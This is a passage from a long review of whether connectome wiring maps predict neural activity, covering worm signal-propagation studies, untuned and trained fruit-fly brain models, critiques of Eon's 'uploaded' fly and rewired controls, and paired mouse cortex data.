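Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton did this for most of the worm's head. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms so that they could activate neurons with a light beam and record neural activity through calcium imaging. They immobilized 113 awake worms for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for up to half a second and recorded the rest. They got data on 23,433 pairs, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. In 1,310 pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably to the first. The true share is probably higher, because their statistical test was strict and they could not classify many of the other pairs either way.

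Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other than neurons without a direct connection, and the chance of a response fell as the number of steps between neurons rose. But a large share of directly connected pairs reliably did not respond.

Randi and colleagues built a simulation to test what the wiring map would predict. It was in effect an untuned connectome model, which uses the measured wiring and parameters fixed in advance. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, inferred from gene expression whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and used standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and let the signal spread along every path. Pairs of neurons with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But over all pairs, R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, meaning that the model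 did worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

Randi and colleagues then adjusted the strengths and signs of the connections to fit their measurements, without adding any connection that was missing from the map. Agreement improved but stayed poor. They also tried to predict which neurons rise and fall together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the untuned model did somewhat better, and the measured responses, which show how signals actually spread, did best.

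Even when free to crawl, worms of this strain moved at about 0.02 millimetres a second once a drug had switched on their light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Their signals may also differ from those of ordinary worms.

### Signals outside the synapses

Part of the mismatch came from chemicals that neurons release outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that release neuropeptides poorly. A smaller share of neuron pairs responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

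A neuron called RID shows the effect most clearly. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, but many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues stimulated it. The wiring predicted no response in three of the neuron types that responded, and their responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four worm connectomes. All three types, however, have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

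Across the whole dataset, 53 pairs responded in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants. Randi and colleagues consider these candidates for communication entirely outside the synapses, and think there are probably more. The responses were about as fast as the others, some within a second. Neuroscientists had mostly thought that neuropeptides slowly adjust how excitable neurons are, and a model that includes them only in that way would miss these responses.

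By then, another team had used gene expression to map the worm's possible peptide signals, matching neurons that make a peptide with neurons that have its receptor. On average, each neuron has more connections in this network than in the synaptic one. Isabel Beets, one of the team's leaders, told The Transmitter that it is no longer accurate to think of the peptide network as merely helping the synaptic one. In an interview in Drug Target Review's *Discovering the principles of nervous system function*, the neuroscientist William Schafer describes the peptide network as much more decentralised than wired networks, which tend to have a small number of hubs. Only experiments like those on RID can show which of the possible peptide connections neurons actually use.

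It is uncertain how far this applies to bigger brains. Randi and colleagues point out that signalling by diffusion may suit the worm because it is so small. The mammalian cortex also has neuropeptides, but distance could make their signals slower, weaker or more local. Results from the worm may therefore lead us to overestimate how much fast signalling a mammal's connectome would miss.

### Comparing the wiring with the signals

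The map could still be right about large-scale organisation even if it is wrong about individual pairs. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this on the same data in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024). For 188 neurons in the head, they built a wiring network with 3,250 links, based on physical connections, and a signalling network with 1,151 links, based on reliable responses. They then used a statistical method to sort each network into communities, which are groups of neurons with similar patterns of links.

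The wiring split into 20 communities and the signalling into six. Only two of the six signalling communities corresponded to a single wiring community, and only one matched closely, with 93% of its neurons in the corresponding wiring community. This signalling community consisted almost entirely of neurons in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has just two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. The hubs, or best-connected neurons, of the two networks had only one pair in common, AVEL and AVER, which help the worm move backwards. Dvali suggests that some of the wired hubs may be active only in certain situations.

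Some of this difference would exist even if every signal travelled through synapses, because a link in the wiring network is one direct connection, while a link in the signalling network is the combined effect of all the routes between two cells. The results show that looking for clusters and hubs in the worm's wiring diagram is not enough to identify its signalling groups, but they do not show that the wires carry few of the signals.

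In a March 2026 talk, *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, Leifer said the two networks share their most extreme features, such as the separate pharynx, but differ dramatically in many others. A modelling study later that year, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, found a similar mismatch. It simulated activity on the worm's wiring and grouped the neurons that synchronised. These groups differed meaningfully from the six that Dvali and colleagues had measured. The comparison is rough because the simulation left out signalling outside synapses and the 20 neurons of the pharynx, where agreement was most likely.

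### Fitting the wiring to recordings

Leifer's group got a very different result when they used the wiring to limit a model and let recordings supply the strengths. Matthew Creamer, Leifer and their colleagues describe the work in a preprint, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. Theirs is a connectome-constrained model, in which only neurons with a measured connection may influence each other directly, while the strengths are fitted to data. In simplified form, the model is:

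next activity = *W* × current activity + effect of the stimulus + noise

Here *W* is a table of connection strengths, with a zero wherever the worm has no synapse. The 188 neurons that Dvali and colleagues compared have 3,250 of the 35,156 possible connections, so setting the rest to zero removes about 91% of the numbers a modeller would otherwise have to find.

Creamer and colleagues fitted the model to recordings from some of the stimulated worms and tested it on others. It predicted the new worms' responses 92% as well as measurements from one group of worms predict another group's. Worms vary, so even those measurements predict imperfectly, and the 92% means that the model came close to the best score the data allow, not that it predicted 92% of the activity. If, for example, the responses of two groups had a correlation of 0.50, a model at 92% of that level would reach 0.46.

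They also ran control models with the same number of connections, but shuffled, and these did much worse. A model with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit many things, so without this control the good score might have come from the fitting alone. The model also predicted responses between neurons that have no direct connection, by passing the signal through intermediate cells. Allowing connections beyond the measured ones did not improve its predictions of how the worms respond to stimulation.

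| Test | What the researchers fitted to recordings | Agreement with the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse counts against correlated activity, 2021 | Nothing | 0.5% to 2.8% of variation |
| Untuned model, Randi and colleagues | Nothing | R² below zero |
| The same model, adjusted | Strengths and signs | Better, but still poor |
| Creamer's connectome-constrained model | Strengths of the measured connections | 92% of reproducibility, in new worms |
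| Creamer's rewired control | Strengths of shuffled connections | Much lower |

Most of these results have the same explanation as the difference between the two versions of the self-exciting neuron. The map shows which neurons can affect each other directly but not how strongly. If a model uses guessed strengths, it makes errors at every connection, and the errors compound as signals pass from cell to cell. The map is very useful when the strengths come from recordings, because it rules out most wrong answers.

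The third row of the table fits this explanation less well, since Randi and colleagues also fitted the strengths of the measured connections and still got poor agreement. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. They compared their model with perfect prediction, which nobody could achieve with data this variable, while Creamer and colleagues compared theirs with the reproducibility of the data. Randi and colleagues also say their fit relies on simplifying assumptions. Measuring how much each of these contributes would require comparing both models on the same scale.

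The evidence on neuropeptides also seems to conflict, because if they carry signals that the map misses, extra connections should have improved Creamer's model, and they didn't. Leifer thinks "most signaling is happening along the wires". The 53 candidate pairs are only 4% of the 1,310 that responded reliably, so missing them might barely change an average over the whole head. Creamer adds that signals outside synapses could still be very important for particular connections, and that differences between worms may hide some of these signals.

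Another possibility is that the fitted strengths absorb the peptide signals. If RID excites a distant neuron through a peptide, the fitting could strengthen a chain of synapses between them until the simulated neuron responds correctly for the wrong reason, which would make the model a good simulation but a flawed emulation. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that no one can tell where the causality in the model comes from, and suggested testing it on a better-understood part of the worm, such as its sensory system. The mutant worms, which release few peptides, could provide another check, because the fitted strengths should still predict their activity well if they reflect real synapses.

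### OpenWorm, BAAIWorm and other working models

Creamer's model predicts how neurons respond to a brief stimulus, which falls far short of reproducing a worm. The model is linear, meaning that doubling a stimulus doubles the response. A linear system has at most one stable state, so it cannot switch between two, whereas a living worm often alternates between crawling forwards and backwards.

*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates that switch in more detail, using a core group of neurons that control the direction of movement and receive signals from over a hundred others. The modellers took the connections from the connectome and worked out the neurons' properties from brain recordings and electrical measurements of single cells. The model reproduces the seemingly random switching and the way groups of neurons synchronise, but only with realistic input, which the modellers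 supply from outside the core. In the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the core settled into a constant state that favoured forward movement when it received no input.

Critics who cite the worm as evidence that AI is far off often point to OpenWorm, an open-source project that began by modeling the worm's body. According to Haspel and colleagues, its developers drew on fairly solid knowledge of the worm's muscles, its surroundings and the physics of swimming. The simulated body can move realistically when software imposes waves of contraction on its muscles. For the nervous system, the developers had the wiring and partial lists of the ion channels in each neuron, but few measurements of how strongly one neuron affects another. Without those measurements, a realistic body provides little evidence that the model's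 neurons work as they do in the worm.

BAAIWorm, which a group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2024, goes further by connecting a brain model to a body. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) lists it among the most detailed simulations so far. BAAIWorm models 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, with realistic shapes and ion channels, and places the body in a simulated environment where its movements change what it senses. The simulated worm zigzags towards food, much as real worms do.

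BAAIWorm's developers adjusted the connections until the simulated neurons were correlated with each other in about the same way as neurons in recorded worms. They also fitted the link between the motor neurons and the muscles so that the body would crawl. A flexible enough link can produce reasonable movement from many different networks, so the zigzag is weaker evidence for the brain model than it looks. Researchers have even used a worm's wiring to drive a simulated fly's body. The correlations are a better test, but many sets of connection strengths could produce them, as Prinz, Bucher and Marder's result suggests.

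OpenWorm and BAAIWorm don't learn, whereas living worms can learn within a minute and remember for up to a day, according to *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*. The paper argues that maps averaged over many trials help explain what a group of neurons generally does, but not why behaviour changes over seconds or minutes. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the worm's state affects which aspects of behaviour some neurons' activity reflects. This would be hard to reproduce in a model with fixed connection strengths.

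Creamer's model has the same limit for another reason. Its connection strengths come from data pooled across many worms, so it describes an average worm and leaves out what any individual worm has learned. It therefore could not pass Kaufman's test, which uses two groups of worms trained in opposite ways.

### What a full attempt would take

Haspel and colleagues think the missing data could be collected. They estimate that a single automated setup could record and stimulate about 50,000 worms a year. That would be enough to measure the effect of every neuron on every other, some 90,000 pairs, and to start measuring the effects of combinations of neurons. Randi and colleagues used 113 ordinary worms and covered about a quarter of those pairs. A project on the larger scale would show whether nobody has emulated the worm because it is hard to model or because nobody had collected enough data.

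Success would be harder to repeat in a mammal. Researchers can combine data from thousands of worms because nearly every neuron has a recognisable counterpart in every other worm. Cells in the mouse cortex do not match one to one between animals, so modellers would have to get far more of their data from each brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that modellers might need to record only a small share of a brain's neurons if its activity follows few enough patterns and most of its signals, like the worm's, travel along the wiring.

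## What the fruit fly's wiring can and cannot do

A model of the worm based on synapse counts and standard assumptions did worse than guessing the average response. The same approach has worked much better in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a model of the fly's brain, fitting almost nothing to data, and used it to predict which neurons make a fly feed or groom. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions. This is the strongest evidence so far that a wiring diagram contains information about what neurons do. Researchers can also test models of the fly more strictly than models of the worm, because they already know what many of the fly's cell types do. For example, activating one type makes a walking fly turn, and activating another makes it walk backwards.

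### A brain model with one adjustable number

Shiu's team gave every neuron the same simple rules, which modellers call leaky integrate-and-fire. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Incoming signals push it up or down, and it drifts back when they stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, resets and ignores further input for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the next neuron, where it adds to the input:

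added input = sign × number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 for excitatory neurons and −1 for inhibitory ones. Much of the input fades before it can change the voltage, so a single spike must arrive through roughly 160 synapses to make a neuron fire on its own. The average connection in the fly has about three synapses, so most neurons fire only when many others signal to them at nearly the same time.

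Nearly all of these constants came from earlier fly models and recordings, as Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues explain in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). The only free parameter was the 0.275, which Shiu's team set so that the taste of sugar would drive the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart. The results held when they changed it by 30%. The model is therefore almost entirely untuned, though fitting that number to part of the feeding circuit gave the feeding predictions a slight advantage that the grooming predictions didn't have.

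The fly model also had an easier test than the worm model. Randi and colleagues compared predicted and measured responses across the worm's head, for every pair of neurons they could. Shiu's team looked at which neurons respond to a taste or a touch and which can set off a movement. A model can get many connection strengths wrong and still pick out the right neurons.

Untuned models have also reproduced other functions of the fly's nervous system. A 2017 model reproduced the activity that tracks the direction a fly is facing, over a wide range of settings. In 2026 another team used simulations of the nerve cord to find a small circuit, of 148 neurons, that generates the rhythm of walking. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) retested this circuit in its original simulator with 32 new sets of parameters, and it kept the rhythm every time. Only three of the 148 neurons are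 interneurons, which link the inputs to the motor neurons, and the rhythm failed when any one of the three was missing. These results all come from simulations, and a living fly may need much more. The small circuit also reportedly loses the full model's ability to change pace with the strength of the stimulus.

### Training on a task instead of recordings

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach in 2024 and let training supply the missing numbers. Their model covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. It has 64 cell types repeated across 721 columns, each of which looks at one spot in the image, for a total of about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. The map fixes which cells connect and through how many synapses. That leaves 734 numbers open:

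- 65 for how quickly each kind of cell responds (one type counts as two);
- 65 for its resting activity;
- 604 for connection strengths, one for each pair of connected types.

All the contacts between two types share one strength, so training has only about one number to adjust for every 2,000 connections.

The team trained 50 versions of the model on clips from an animated film to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of the image moves. None used recordings from a fly's neurons. Yet the trained models predict the responses of many real cell types, as Dhawan reports in *FlyHack* (2026), and the versions that did the task better tended to have more realistic cells.

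In larger brains, training a model on a suitable task might partly replace the recordings that nobody can make. But modellers have to know what a circuit is for before they can choose the task. They know this for motion vision circuits, but for few others.

The task also leaves some details unsettled. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points to two groups among the 50 versions that give one type of motion-detecting cell opposite preferred directions. Their average errors on the task are nearly identical, at 5.297 and 5.316, though at most one group can be right about the fly.

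### An untuned network meets 15 known pathways

Shiu's model has no nerve cord and no body. Minnick and colleagues added both. They ran Shiu's equations and constants on Bates and colleagues' map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, without retuning anything. Their network has 172,433 units and 35.7 million synapses. It includes every cell in the map's connection list, including 6,404 that the map labels as glia or other non-neuronal tissue.

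They first tested the network without the body, on 15 pathways. Fly researchers already knew each pathway's role in behaviour. Before each test, they wrote down what would count as success. Stimulating the start of the pathway had to produce the expected response at its target. The response also had to disappear in a rewired control, which kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but shuffled which neurons it connected to.

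Seven pathways passed. Sugar-sensing neurons reach the proboscis motor neuron through 38 relay cells that supply 7.6% of its input, and stimulating them made it fire. Adding a bitter taste suppressed the response, as it does in the animal. Minnick and colleagues had predicted in writing that this test would fail, because the last step of the bitter pathway is mostly excitatory. Two tests of neurons that detect approaching objects also passed, as did two steering pathways and a command for grooming with the front legs. The other eight gave mixed or negative results:

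| Pathway | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Escape neuron to jump muscle | Works after the addition of a connection by hand | The map lacks electrical synapses |
| Another steering neuron | Works only from the left, and only with background activity | The network is silent at rest |
| Neuron for walking forward or freezing | Suppresses the legs, with background activity | Contradicts the written prediction but fits freezing |
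| Backward-walking neuron | Drives a few leg neurons | The model cannot show which way the legs step |
| Sugar sensors on the legs | No response | They supply only 0.02% of the target's input |
| One type of approach detector alone | No response at the planned strength, some at twice that | It supplies 2.2% of the target's input |
| Visual neuron for retreat | No response | Unexplained |
| Visual neuron for courtship | Responds, but so does the rewired control | The response does not depend on the measured wiring |

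One simple rule accounts for much of this. Signals generally get through pathways that supply at least 2% of a target neuron's input, and do not get through those that supply 0.03% or less. If the rule holds in living flies, modellers could use it to predict where a map is likely to be enough. The boundary depends on the model's value of 0.275 millivolts per synapse, so it would be different in another model.

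The escape pathway shows how a small omission can break a behaviour. When something looms towards a fly, visual neurons excite a pair of large cells, the giant fibres, which trigger a jump. In the network, the giant fibres fire but the jump muscle's motor neurons don't respond, because the giant fibres make only 13 chemical synapses onto them, or 0.5% of their input. In the animal, the signal reaches the motor neurons through electrical synapses, which the network omits. Minnick and colleagues had to add a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side before the motor neurons responded, and 208 before they fired in response to every giant-fibre spike.

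The steering neurons failed less obviously. In a walking fly, a neuron called DNa02 turns the animal towards its own side by shortening the strides on that side, so it works by reducing activity. A silent network has no activity to reduce, and stimulating DNa02 there instead raised activity on its own side. This met the written criterion, which required only stronger leg signals on that side. But in the simulated body, stronger signals on one side turn the fly away from that side, so DNa02 and the other steering pathway among the seven passes would steer the fly the wrong way.

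Adding weak random input to every neuron made the simulated DNa02 behave more like it does in a living fly. DNa02 then lowered activity on its own side, though by slightly less than the criterion for a clear effect. But the same input weakened the response to sugar so much that it no longer passed its test. Real brains have ongoing activity suited to each circuit, and applying the same level of random input to every circuit is a poor substitute.

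### Too many active memory cells

The largest error was in the sense of smell. The fly stores memories of odours in the mushroom body, which contains about 4,500 Kenyon cells in this map. In a living fly, 5% to 10% of these cells respond to a given odour, so different odours activate mostly different cells. In the network, 68% responded to either of two test odours, and 90% of the most active cells were the same for both odours, which would make it hard to remember one without the other.

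Minnick and colleagues traced the error to the first relay for smell. Two groups of neurons there excite each other, and in the model this loop sustains itself once started, so about two thirds of the Kenyon cells keep firing after the odour has gone. In the fly, much of this excitation passes through electrical synapses, and inhibition outweighs it. The model lacks electrical synapses and counts each chemical synapse in the loop at full strength. Reducing the output of 105 of the neurons to 15% brought the active share of Kenyon cells down to about 6%. The researchers had set an acceptable range of 3% to 15% before trying any values. But the repair relies on measurements from living flies, so the repaired network is no longer fully untuned.

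Part of the excess activity comes from a mistake in the map's transmitter predictions. A large neuron called APL normally quiets the Kenyon cells, but software predicted that it releases acetylcholine, so in the model it excites them. Correcting the sign lowers the active share from 68% to 42%, which is still far too high. The software's prediction gives the wrong sign for about 4.5% of the 60,448 neurons for which the map lists one verified transmitter.

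### What the wiring contributed to navigation

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with realistic joints and physics. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own random input, walked through nine arenas that held 32 odour sources behind walls. The odour and nearby objects determined how the sensory neurons fired, and the leg motor neurons determined the size of each leg's steps. The researchers did not train any part of this interface.

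| Controller | Average sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired control | 5.80 (18%) |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |
| Program that knows where the sources are, but stops at walls | 29.00 (91%) |

The gap between 95% and 18% is large, and every fly with the measured wiring did better than every rewired fly. The flies also needed their senses to reach the sources. When the researchers rotated a fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed its earlier leg commands, it reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when the network could respond to what the fly sensed.

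But the direction of each turn comes from a rule that the researchers wrote, which compares the odour on the left and right of the head. The network supplies only one number, the valence, which determines whether the fly approaches the odour and how strongly. The valence is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons that promote approach, minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. It averaged 1.41 with the measured wiring and 0.11 with the rewired network.

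In a simpler arena with three sources, Minnick and colleagues replaced this number with a constant 1.44. Flies without a mushroom body then reached all three sources, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. A constant could therefore replace most of what the mushroom body's wiring had contributed to this task. The researchers accept that the experiment does not show the connectome computes the turn.

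The flies also navigated well when the network's internal activity was wrong. In these runs, its sense of smell had not yet been repaired, and about three quarters of the mushroom body's neurons were active. By Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, the result is a fairly successful simulation of a fly finding food, but a poor emulation of its brain.

The difference showed when Minnick and colleagues added learning. Their rule weakens certain synapses from Kenyon cells onto output neurons if both are active during a punishment signal. With the unrepaired network, all 20 flies approached an odour before training, and none did after six sessions that paired it with punishment. But flies punished without the odour avoided it just as much, because their Kenyon cells fired even without an odour. So although the unrepaired network could find food, it could not learn to link punishment to an odour.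 With the repaired network, none of the 20 flies punished with the odour approached it, while all 20 punished without it still did.

### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, several months before this work, Eon Systems had released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. A display of flashing neurons accompanies it. Andregg, the company's founder, called it "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more cautious and lists where each part came from:

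| Part of the virtual fly | Source |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's untuned model of the FlyWire map |
| Vision | Lappalainen's trained model, which hardly affects the fly's behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Link from brain to body | A few known neurons, with conversion rules that Eon chose by hand |
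| Nerve cord | None |

Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals between brain and body. When virtual dust builds up, it activates touch neurons on the antennae. They excite a neuron that commands grooming, and a controller then carries out the movements. Other neurons set the walking speed, the turns and the start of feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, and the program uses only a few of them. Eon compares these few to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which you can use to predict a lot about where the car will go without modeling the engine.

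Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is right, because machine learning can produce it. The virtual fly's walk comes from machine learning, although The Decoder contrasted the project with earlier ones that relied on machine learning instead of brain data. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes another virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by a network trained on the movements of real flies.

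The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, makes a similar criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that the body's controllers would turn even badly timed signals into steps, so the video can look right even when the brain model is wrong. The surroundings may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at any moment. The foundation wants to know whether the model's internal compass works like a fly's, whether its responses change with its state as a fly's do, and whether it keeps an individual animal's memories. Eon says its model largely lacks learning and internal states such as hunger, so its fly would fail at least the last two tests.

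The company's accuracy figures did not settle the argument. The launch announcement, as carried by Human Progress, says Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That earlier model had no body, so the figure does not measure how closely the virtual fly resembles a real one. Andregg separately cited "91% behavior accuracy", but a reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour could not work out what it meant.

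Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed with the critics in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon also warns in its technical account against taking the demonstration as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. These are fair descriptions of useful engineering, but they are hard to reconcile with the word "uploaded".

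Similar videos followed in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's map. People connected the map to computer games and robots. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the rhythm game demonstration said it had learned a single track and could not play others.

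### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's walking reveals little about the brain model connected to it. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302-neuron network to a virtual fly body and called the result a "digital sphinx". The body sends sensory signals to the worm's neurons, and a separate artificial network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The team trained this separate network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, until the body walked like a fly.

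A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk on six must have come from the trained converter. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that even about 300 neurons produce activity varied enough for a converter to be trained to move the legs. Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory at Janelia built the virtual fly trained on real movements, suspects that a random network connected the way Eon connected its brain model might walk too. He said nobody could tell, because Eon had not published the details.

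Minnick and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they trained no converter and their rewired control did badly. Their experiment with a constant valence suggests a related problem, which is that a rule researchers write by hand can also account for much of a model's performance. Replacing the brain with something very simple is a good way to find out how much the rule contributes.

### Three ways to compare real and shuffled wiring

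A rewired control looks like the obvious remedy for the sphinx problem, but Liu shows that its result can depend on how modellers choose the quantities that a map leaves out, such as the strength of each synapse. Liu compares three procedures:

1. Tune the model until it works with the real wiring, then use the same settings for the shuffled wiring.
2. Tune each wiring separately and compare their best results.
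3. Tune each wiring separately, but only within limits set by measurements of living flies.

The first procedure can favour the real wiring even when wiring makes no difference. Suppose the real and shuffled wirings each work at half of all possible settings, independently of each other. If a modeller keeps only the settings at which the real wiring works, it will succeed every time and the shuffled one half the time. Liu checked for this bias by labelling one shuffled network "real" and comparing it with others of the same kind. The mislabelled network did better on average for all six kinds of shuffle. For one kind, its false advantage was 0.18, compared with 0.42 for the real wiring.

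Liu then applied the procedures to models of the mushroom body and of the fly's internal compass. The mushroom body model learns 60 odours in sequence, some with reward and some with punishment, and its score is the accuracy of its memory at the end. The compass model has to keep track of a direction in the dark. The table gives the score of the real wiring minus that of the shuffled one:

| Feature of the wiring | Shared settings | Each tuned separately | Separately, within measured limits |
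|---|---|---|---|
| Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Compass wiring | +0.72 | about +0.6 | no measurements available |

The first claim reverses when more of the active Kenyon cells belong to the α′β′ subtype. The real wiring outperforms the shuffled wiring when that subtype's share of active cells is below about 15%, but does worse when it is above about 22%. Tuning the model until it works tends to select a low share. But α′β′ cells are the most excitable subtype, and imaging of living flies puts their share at about 44%. Near that value, the model with the real wiring met the standard for learning at only one of 120 settings. Since flies do learn, Liu concludes that something is wrong with the model and that the comparison provides little evidence about the fly's wiring.

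The other two claims hold up. Separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment help under all three procedures. The real compass wiring could hold a direction at 42% of the settings Liu tried, while networks with thoroughly shuffled wiring never could. These results suggest that some broad features of the fly's wiring matter under a wide range of assumptions, even where it is unclear how much the finer details contribute.

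In the visual model, Liu reversed the direction of every connection across the image, which amounts to rotating the network by 180 degrees. If its other parts adapt to the rotation, the rotated network can do the task almost as well as the original, with an error at most about 0.07 higher in the typical version. With the original settings, it did worse in all 50 versions than networks whose connections Liu had scrambled in space. The usual comparison therefore ranks a network that can nearly match the original below scrambled ones. Retraining for 20,000 steps did not correct this ranking.

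Minnick's rewired control has some of the same weakness, because both networks use Shiu's settings. Nobody tuned those settings to this map, but Shiu's team had chosen the synapse strength so that another fly's real wiring would work. At that strength, only 2% of the neurons in the rewired mushroom body were active in the one run recorded in full. Stronger synapses might have made more neurons active, and because 75 of the 104 output neurons promote approach, a more active rewired network could plausibly have produced the positive valence that navigation requires. The 18% is good evidence that rewiring breaks the network at Shiu's settings, but not that it would do so at every reasonable setting.

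### One map, fifty different models

Dhawan tested the 50 trained versions of the visual model for a related problem. They often work in different ways, even though they share the same wiring and learned the same task.

In the fly, two families of cells, T4 and T5, detect motion. When Dhawan silenced their output, 40 of the 50 versions could handle at most two of eight test clips, but two versions still handled six. Dhawan also looked for a small set of cell types that would be enough to keep T4 and T5 working as they do in the full model, and found one in 25 of the 50 versions. Someone who studied a single version could have reached either conclusion about which cells matter.

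A list of successful predictions might also overstate how closely the versions match the fly. Each subtype of T4 and T5 prefers motion in one direction. Across all 50 versions, 190 of 400 preferred directions fell within 45 degrees of the fly's, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The ten versions with the best task scores did better, with 51 of 80 on a second measure.

Dhawan also tested the model on visual illusions. Flies turn in response to certain still patterns of light and dark, as if the patterns were moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the model's 50 versions would respond in the same way. Only three responded that way to each of the pattern's two forms, and none did to both. In another illusion, a moving pattern seems to reverse direction because its contrast flips with every step. Many versions reproduced this one, but so did ordinary image-processing networks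 that Dhawan trained on the same task without any fly wiring. The ordinary networks differ from the fly model in several other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wiring, but it does mean that reproducing an illusion is not enough to show that the connectome is responsible.

### What a convincing test must include

Nobody has yet tested a fly model in a way that rules out all of these problems. Such a test would need:

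- a full account of which numbers came from the map, which came from other experiments and which came from training, including those in the link between brain and body;
- predictions written down in advance, about behaviour that the modellers did not use to set any of those numbers;
- substitutes for the brain in the same body, such as a shuffled network, another animal's network and a constant signal;
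- as much tuning for the substitutes as for the real wiring, within the limits of what researchers have measured in flies;
- repeated runs over many settings, or many trained versions, with a report of how often the result holds;
- comparisons of the model's internal activity with recordings, both while the fly acts and while it rests;
- matching interventions, in which researchers silence or activate the same neurons in the model and in living flies.

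Shiu's team did well on the last point, and Minnick and colleagues on the second. Comparing internal activity is probably the most demanding, because it requires experiments that no map can replace. Minnick and colleagues could see that 68% was wrong only because others had measured how many Kenyon cells respond in living flies. They knew to add a connection to the escape pathway because anatomists had already found electrical synapses there. Modellers of larger brains will have far fewer such findings to check against, unless they record the activity of the same tissue before mapping it.

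## Mouse cortex and larval zebrafish, mapped and recorded together

Unlike the worm's neurons, individual cells in the mouse cortex have no exact counterparts in other mice, so testing whether wiring predicts activity there requires mapping and recording the same cells. If a model built from the map alone could predict the recordings, modellers might be able to skip recording in larger brains, where nobody can record most of the neurons. If it could not, even a complete map of a mouse brain would not give them all the numbers they need.

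### The MICrONS mouse

The largest paired dataset comes from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), the project that produced the map of mouse visual cortex. The mapped block includes parts of the primary visual cortex and of three higher visual areas, which process its output. Bae and colleagues recorded about 75,900 neurons, all excitatory, over 14 sessions in a week. They recorded only roughly 8,000 at a time, so the data do not show what all these cells were doing at any one moment.

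To find the recorded cells in the map, the team lined up the two sets of images using 2,934 landmarks visible in both, mostly cell bodies and the branching points of blood vessels. The alignment was off by 3.8 micrometres on average, less than the width of a typical cell body. Experts then matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods each matched more than 34,000, and agreed with the experts 83% to 84% of the time. Where both methods gave the same answer, they agreed with the experts 89% of the time, so about one in ten of these recordings is probably still attached to the wrong cell.

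The wiring has larger gaps. The 1,433 neurons with proofread axons are less than 2% of the roughly 84,000 that the team has separated from their neighbours. One well-traced neuron makes 1,412 synapses onto other cells. About three quarters lead to an identifiable cell, and only 365 (26%) lead to a cell with a matched recording. The map also stops at the edges of the block, but many signals that drive these neurons come from outside it.

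### Do neurons with similar responses connect?

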